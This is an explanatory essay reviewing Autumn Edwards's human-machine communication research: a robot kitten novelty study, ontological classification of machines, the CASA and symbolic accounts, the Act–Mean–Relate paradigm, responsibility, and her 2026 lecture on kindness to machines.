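During the COVID-19 pandemic, the lab gave robot kittens to 17 students at a large Midwestern university that had moved most of its classes online. *Novelty Experience in Prolonged Interaction* (Abendschein, Edwards and Edwards, 2022) reports on interviews with nine of the students, six men and three women aged 19 to 30. The kitten cost $65, has soft fur and weighs about a pound. It purrs, meows and kneads with its paws when someone strokes its back, which is its only way of detecting people. It cannot walk or learn.

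After six weeks, Abendschein interviewed each student once by video for about 40 minutes. The questions covered, in order, what students had expected, opening the box, and how they used the kitten by the end. All three researchers read the transcripts, agreed on six themes and sorted passages under them. The students had also completed weekly surveys about stress, loneliness and their interactions with the kitten, but the researchers did not analyze those for this paper.

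Abendschein and colleagues studied how people experience the novelty of robots, which researchers often treat as a burst of excitement that must wear off before people's real reactions appear. They distinguish three sources of novelty: what people imagine beforehand, what they discover about the machine, and what other people contribute.

The students drew their expectations from films, videos of advanced robots and their own pets. Five said they had expected too much, including one who had three cats at home and wanted more catlike behavior. Five described a pleasant surprise, and at least one student reported both. Some had pictured hard white plastic and liked the fur. People also bring everyday social expectations to robots they have only imagined. In *Imagining human–robot encounters* (2026), participants wrote 158 stories about meeting a robot at a youth center, and the bad encounters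 involved failures such as rudeness or not responding.

In the first days, the students experimented with the kitten and learned what it could do. Then most lost interest. "It just kind of blended into the rest of my life," one said. Several moved it from the living room to a bedroom or desk, where they stroked it during breaks from work. One student kept hoping that it would learn something new, although it could not learn.

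Other people could restore the excitement or spoil it. One student had been thrilled until her boyfriend watched the kitten and asked, "is that all it does." Another took her kitten to her six-year-old niece, who loved it and could not have a cat because her father was allergic. A third named his kitten Meatball and introduced it to every guest. He had thought of it as a way to relieve stress and was surprised by how many conversations it started.

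Abendschein and colleagues conclude that novelty is a renewable resource, which people can regain after they know a machine well. This conclusion depends partly on their use of the word "novelty", which they acknowledge came to mean much the same as interest or engagement after the first encounters. In the narrower sense of discovering something unknown, the kitten's novelty largely ran out, and the usual view was right. The students' interest did return, usually because someone else was seeing the kitten for the first time.

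Interviews like these are good evidence of what the kitten meant to the people who lived with it, and they revealed things no one had thought to put in a questionnaire. They are weaker evidence of change from week to week, because the students were recalling six weeks in one sitting, and being asked about a period from beginning to end can lead people to describe excitement followed by decline. The weekly surveys, which were not analyzed, would have been a useful check on this.

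The nine were also those available for an interview. The researchers write that no new themes were emerging after seven interviews, but this does not make the group representative even of the 17. It is unclear how isolated the students were, because they took their classes online but many described roommates, relatives and visitors.

Eight of the nine talked about comfort, though some said they hadn't felt much. One student with COVID, alone in a room for ten days and separated from her husband, remembered the robot kitten she had put aside weeks before. Stroking it helped for the first few days, then helped less. The lab had earlier found that students felt less stressed after 15 minutes or less with robot animals during finals week. Her account supports that finding but gives some reason to doubt that the benefit grows with time. Without a comparison group, nobody can say whether an ordinary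 stuffed cat would have done as well.

Living with the kitten also meant being seen with it, a problem that rarely comes up in a laboratory. One student was embarrassed when neighbors her own age heard it meow in her arms. Several said they enjoyed the kitten but thought such a robot would better suit children, older adults or people with dementia. A person's private rating of a robot after a short meeting may therefore be a poor predictor of whether they will keep using it.

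In the first-encounter experiments, uncertainty fell after a short meeting, which looked like an improvement. The students with kittens also soon knew exactly what to expect, but many of them got bored as a result. The comparison is loose because the experiments were about partners in conversation and the kitten could only meow. A robot that talks may take longer to become predictable.

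## Essays and lectures on what machines are to us

The students who took home robot kittens all had the same machine, but one compared it with real cats and another saw it as a way to relieve stress. They expected different things of it because they had put it in different categories. Edwards calls this ontological classification, which means deciding whether a communication partner is a human, an animal, a machine or some other kind of being. Her theoretical essays began with how people classify machines and, over eight years, turned to whether that classification should decide what counts as communication.

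### Human, animal or machine

Edwards set out the idea in "Animals, Humans, and Machines," the first chapter of Guzman's *Human-Machine Communication* (2018), a collection that grew out of a 2016 conference in Fukuoka, Japan. She had noticed that some people who met a humanoid robot treated it like a person, some like a pet and others like a computer. For the chapter, she studied which two people would group together out of a human, a chimpanzee and a robot. According to Guzman's *Ontological Boundaries Between Humans and Computers and the Implications for Human-Machine Communication* (2020), people saw the human and the chimpanzee as more alike because both have a biological or divine origin, whereas people build robots. Edwards also discussed the other two pairings, one that groups the human with the robot and one that sets the human apart from both.

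Other expectations follow from the category. Fortunati and Edwards (2021) later summarized the argument in *Moving Ahead With Human-Machine Communication*: a person who meets an unfamiliar partner asks what it is, and the answer brings to mind a stereotype of what such things do, which guides the choice of script. Classifying another human takes no effort. The roboticist Kerstin Dautenhahn, whom Guzman quotes, observed that a shopper may wonder who a human sales assistant is but already knows what the assistant is. With a robot, the shopper has to find out whether it understands English or knows what blue is.

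What a robot's words mean to its owner, and how she should respond, depend on what she thinks the robot is. Suppose a household robot says "Don't go yet" as its owner puts on her coat. From a human companion, the words would be a request, and leaving without answering would be rude. If she thinks of the robot as a pet, they are more like a whine at the door, a sign of attachment that calls for a pat but no explanation. If she thinks of it as a machine, they may mean that an update is unfinished, or that the manufacturer wants her to use it longer.

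Edwards applied the same reasoning to actions. She asked whether it was wrong to destroy hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot that vandals wrecked in Philadelphia in 2015. Guzman reports that people's ideas of which beings were alike affected how they judged others' treatment of a robot. The influence could also run the other way, since feeling sorry for hitchBOT might make someone more willing to see a robot as kin.

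In her own study, Guzman examined where people draw the line between humans and machines without bodies. She analyzed interviews with 73 American adults, 46 from a project on voice assistants such as Siri and 27 from one on software that writes news. The key question was "What is the difference between humans and computers?" Origin came up again. People also mentioned autonomy, intelligence, emotion, the typical flaws of humans and computers, and the difference between using a tool and being one. Guzman found that some of these boundaries were blurring as software imitated human qualities such as emotion.

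Guzman studied other machines with another method and also found that people cited origin, which is good support for Edwards's finding. However, her question presupposes a difference, and two-thirds of her interviewees had at least a bachelor's degree. Origin is also the distinction that technical progress is least likely to remove, because people will still have made a program even if it becomes more autonomous or seems more emotional. Someone may therefore keep classifying a chatbot as a machine while talking to it much as they talk to a friend.

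Edwards connects these ideas with her experiments in "Human or Machine? Interactive Implications of Ontological Classification," a talk she gave at CITS, a research center at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The abstract describes the studies of the human-to-human interaction script as part of a wider effort to explain how cues about what kind of partner people have affect communication. On this reading, the word "robot" lowered people's expectations in those studies because it changed how they classified their partner before anyone had spoken.

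### Why people respond to robots socially

Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, the founders of CASA, argued in 1996 that people respond socially to media without thinking because the human brain evolved in a world where anything that behaved socially really was a person. In their view, people correct themselves only when they stop to consider what they are dealing with. In their 2021 editorial, Fortunati and Edwards grant that CASA is useful for predicting immediate reactions, but argue that it "will not be sufficient" for social robotics, where designers can make machines that closely resemble people rather than just add a few social cues. They also doubt that the brain's evolution fully explains why people treat machines socially.

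Fortunati and Edwards point out that people have met humanlike machines before. In the second half of the 18th century, the Jaquet-Droz workshop built androids that wrote, drew and played music, and the public needed time to understand what they were. People have had far longer practice with stories, and readers of a novel agree to believe in its world for a while. Following the semiotician Umberto Eco, Fortunati and Edwards distinguish readers who take a story as true, those who knowingly play along, and those who stand back to interpret it. They suggest that people bring these habits to machines, and that many start with the first, naive kind of reading because the technology is new to them.

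Their most original proposal is that people may treat a robot as a symbol of a human. They recall students who, dismayed when classmates abused female-voiced assistants, asked those classmates whether they treated the women in their lives this way. The students knew that Alexa is not a woman, but they thought that it represents women and that disrespect for the symbol harms the people it stands for. Citizens similarly handle a flag carefully out of respect for the nation.

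The proposal has some historical support. "Computer" was a job title before it named a machine. Astronomers in the 1700s divided the calculations for the return of Halley's Comet among human computers, and employers later hired many women for such work because they could pay them less. The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, in which artificial workers rebel against their masters. Fortunati and Edwards add that people who fear losing their jobs to robots should consider how much their employers already treat them as robots.

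The old-brain account explains politeness to Alexa as a lapse of attention, so the politeness should fade when people think about what Alexa is. If it is instead respect for what Alexa represents, as the symbolic account holds, reflection should leave it intact or even strengthen it. Researchers could test this by having some users consider the assistant's nature before they speak to it. Until then, the students' remarks remain anecdotal, and Fortunati and Edwards themselves call their account a sketch. Their suggestion that modern people have become worse at telling simulation from reality has weaker support. They cite a meta-analysis as evidence of falling IQ, but it found that IQ had risen for a century and that the gains had recently slowed.

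### Gender, the home and a seat at the table

In *Gender and Human-Machine Communication* (2022), Fortunati and Edwards argue that designers made the telephone, the mobile phone, the computer and the robot first and primarily for men. By their account, few differences between women and men remained in face-to-face communication, and feminism had shifted power within the family toward women. They argue that the new technologies gave men back some of their advantage, and that women had to work for a long time to adapt each one to their own needs.

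The two trace this pattern to housework. They write in a feminist Marxist tradition that regards women's unpaid work at home as the source of their weaker position elsewhere. Much of that work is talk, care and companionship. They argue that when a device takes over some of it, a company can profit directly from what women used to provide, and the work loses value.

One example is Azuma Hikari, a product they had discussed in their 2021 editorial. The Japanese company Gatebox designed this hologram of a young woman as a "comforting bride." In a study the journal published, Liu found that the product puts its user in the role of wage earner and master-like husband.

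Hikari was clearly designed for a male user, but the thesis is much harder to support for the telephone. It makes two claims, one about whom designers had in mind and one about who gained power, and each needs its own evidence. Fortunati and Edwards point to gaps between women and men in access to technology and skill with it. These gaps fit the thesis but could also come from differences in income or schooling.

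In another editorial, *Framing the Psycho-Social and Cultural Aspects of Human-Machine Communication*, Fortunati and Edwards (2022) urged researchers to "claim a seat at the table" early in design and testing, and in law, policy and ethics. Researchers who wait for a technology to spread can only react to it. They based this advice on meliorism, the philosopher William James's view that the world can get better or worse depending on what people choose.

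Fortunati and Edwards took aviation as a warning. Andrew Prahl and colleagues had studied an online forum where pilots discussed the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and some pilots described automation as a contest in which every gain for the machine was a loss for them. Fortunati and Edwards concluded that the industry had not made clear how pilots and machines should divide the work, and that airlines paid more attention to the machines than to the pilots. They asked what part regulators should play but did not propose a specific rule.

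In the same editorial, Fortunati and Edwards defend experiments, the lab's favorite method. They concede that experiments are simplified and unrealistic, but say they allow researchers to study machines that are not yet common. This is a fair defense of asking people about robots they have never met, but it depends on researchers guessing roughly which machines will become common. In 2016, Ware reported that Autumn and Chad Edwards expected people would soon be shaking hands with robots like ASIMO. Ten years later, most people who talk to a machine talk to a chatbot or voice assistant with no body.

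### The Act–Mean–Relate paradigm

Edwards's next editorials were about what holds the field together. In *Defining Dialogues*, Prahl and Edwards (2023) used the philosophy of science to encourage researchers to challenge their assumptions and work across fields. Edwards and Etzrodt (2025) gave a fuller account in *Being and becoming in human–machine communication*, describing HMC as "trans-ontological," meaning that it studies communication between beings of different kinds.

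Edwards and Etzrodt focus on the symbols that partners exchange and the relation that develops between them. They see communication as a way of constructing social reality together, so they ask how a machine comes to have presence and legitimacy as a partner. This differs from an older, familiar account that starts with minds, in which a speaker intends to share a thought and a listener recognizes that intention. On that account, a machine without thoughts cannot communicate, however fluent it is.

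Edwards and Etzrodt's critique of human exceptionalism follows from the idea that communication depends on what happens between partners. If it does, researchers have no reason to reserve it for humans in advance. Banks and de Graaf had taken a similar view in 2020 in *Toward an Agent-Agnostic Transmission Model*, which called for regarding human and machine roles "in a more egalitarian fashion." Edwards and Etzrodt do not treat the partners as identical, though. They point to the interpretive labor of making a machine intelligible, and to a tension between the logic of computation and the logic of relationships.

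This is compatible with the 2018 chapter's emphasis on categories if the categories belong to the people in the conversation. The owner in the coat still decides whether the robot is more like a friend or an appliance, and her decision still shapes what she hears. According to the later essay, researchers should not use that distinction to decide in advance whether she and the robot are communicating.

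Edwards and Etzrodt also treat design as a third party to the exchange. When the robot says "Don't go yet," its designers have already influenced what it can say and when, perhaps to keep people using it. This complicates Edwards's 2019 remark that people had begun talking to technology, not through it. In *Communication*, Bialski, Brunton and Bunz (2019) wrote of the entities that people communicate "to, with, and through," and a designed companion may fill all three roles at once.

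Under the Act–Mean–Relate paradigm, machines can take part in communication because they can act, signify and relate. In the example, the robot acts by speaking just as its owner is about to leave, which may delay her. Its words signify something, partly because she interprets them. The exchange also puts them in a relation, perhaps that of someone leaving and someone left behind, though the relation is different if she laughs and tells it to finish its update.

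In *The epistemic power of human–machine communication*, Etzrodt and Edwards (2026) develop the paradigm further by describing agency and meaning as accomplishments that emerge in a situation rather than fixed properties. On this view, whether a robot has agency has no general answer, so a researcher would study a particular case, such as how a robot's words came to count as a request in one home on one evening. They also emphasize "sociomorphic" approaches, which allow that people can experience a machine as social without imagining it to be human.

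Etzrodt and Edwards also make a historical argument in the editorial, drawing on philosophers from Aristotle to Marx and Heidegger to show that communicative machines challenge several long-settled ideas about humans and machines at once. They call HMC a "seismograph" for such changes in how people understand knowledge, and a practice that helps bring them about.

The paradigm accounts for a recurring finding in Edwards's research, that people judge the same sort of machine differently depending on the situation, but it is less clear what evidence would count against it. A traffic light changes what drivers do, carries a meaning and determines who gives way. If that is enough to count as a relation, the paradigm covers far more than anyone would call a communication partner. Excluding traffic lights would require a clear criterion for when a relation exists.

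### Understanding, feeling and responsibility

A researcher could describe every move in a conversation with a machine and still not know whether the machine understood any of it. This matters outside philosophy too. A lonely man's digital companion might tell him that it missed him. If he believes it and the companion felt nothing, he is mistaken about something important to him, and an account of how the two relate may never reveal the mistake.

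Edwards and Etzrodt's approach moves attention to something researchers can observe, without requiring anyone to deny inner states. Maslova (2026), who cites their essay, makes a similar choice in *Communication 4.0*. She sets aside whether computational systems have humanlike consciousness and asks whether their participation changes how communication is organized. That is a reasonable way to study how machines affect journalism or education, but it does not help the lonely man.

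Edwards had answered the question more directly in the 2021 editorial, where she and Fortunati listed ways in which a present-day robot differs from a human. It has no mother or infancy and shares no meals. It is not conscious of itself, feels no emotions, and has no goals "beyond carrying out a pre-assigned program." They supported the last three claims mostly by citing other thinkers, and acknowledged that robots and ideas of humanity both change. The remark about programs fits language models less well than it fitted the scripted Pepper. But the list is compatible with the later paradigm, since a machine could feel nothing and still be a partner in communication.

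A more practical problem is who is responsible if agency emerges from the situation as a whole. If a chatbot persuades someone to stop taking a necessary medicine, the company can blame the user's questions and the user can blame the chatbot's answers. Etzrodt and Edwards argue that machines' participation reorganizes accountability, knowledge and trust, and that HMC should examine this, but that doesn't settle who must answer for the advice.

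Treating design as a third party partly addresses this worry by drawing attention to the company, which people may otherwise overlook. In the correspondence-bias experiment, participants attributed even an assigned, unpopular speech to the robot's own attitude. The philosopher Marinus Ferreira offers a more definite solution. He accepts that humans and machines produce some communication together, and proposes treating them as a collective with enough internal structure to act in a coordinated way. Others could then hold the collective responsible as they do other collaborations. The proposal suits a newsroom where an editor approves what the software writes, but a private chat between one user and a commercial chatbot has much less of this structure.

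### Kindness to machines

Edwards gave a lecture titled "Talking to Machines" at Nebraska Wesleyan University on February 27, 2026. As Wendt (2026) reported in *Communication scholar has relationship advice for you and AI*, she asked why people wonder whether to be polite to a chatbot when nobody wonders this about a hammer. She then showed a video of Boston Dynamics engineers kicking a four-legged robot to test its balance, and the students gasped. According to Wendt, YouTube's algorithm had blocked the video because it could not distinguish the kicks from cruelty to a real animal.

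"Anthropomorphism is a feature, not a bug, in who we are," Edwards told the students. Reeves and Nass had explained such reactions as an old brain's error. Edwards sees them as normal for beings who relate to others by default. The students knew they were watching a robot, so they were not simply mistaking it for something else. But a gasp is fast and involuntary, as the old-brain explanation predicts, so their reaction to the video doesn't show which explanation is right.

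Edwards gave two ethical reasons for being kind to machines. In virtue ethics, conduct is judged by the character it forms, so a person who curses at a chatbot should ask what they are becoming. In relational ethics, the concern is what kind of world people create together if they treat abuse as normal. Neither reason requires the machine to feel anything, but both assume that cruelty to machines makes people crueler or makes cruelty more acceptable. Immanuel Kant argued much the same about cruelty to animals. Long-term studies are needed to test whether it is true of robots.

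Edwards also warned that kindness has risks, because warmth toward a machine can lead to trust and then to intimacy. Many of the companies that use AI, she said, "are coming for our intimacies." In the 2022 editorial, she and Fortunati had similarly described the home as the place where the largest technology companies extract the most value. Edwards compared AI to the airplane, whose invention was also the invention of the plane crash. In Wendt's account, she did not propose any regulation. A person can follow both pieces of her advice, for example by saying "please" to a chatbot without confiding in it.

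Edwards said she was not sure that machines deserve full moral consideration, but that they should be "at least a blip on our moral radar." In 2021 she had put her name to the statement that robots do not feel emotions. She may have become less certain of this as the machines changed, or she may think that moral consideration does not depend on feeling alone. If it does depend on feeling, people would most need evidence about machines' inner states, which her recent essays draw attention away from.
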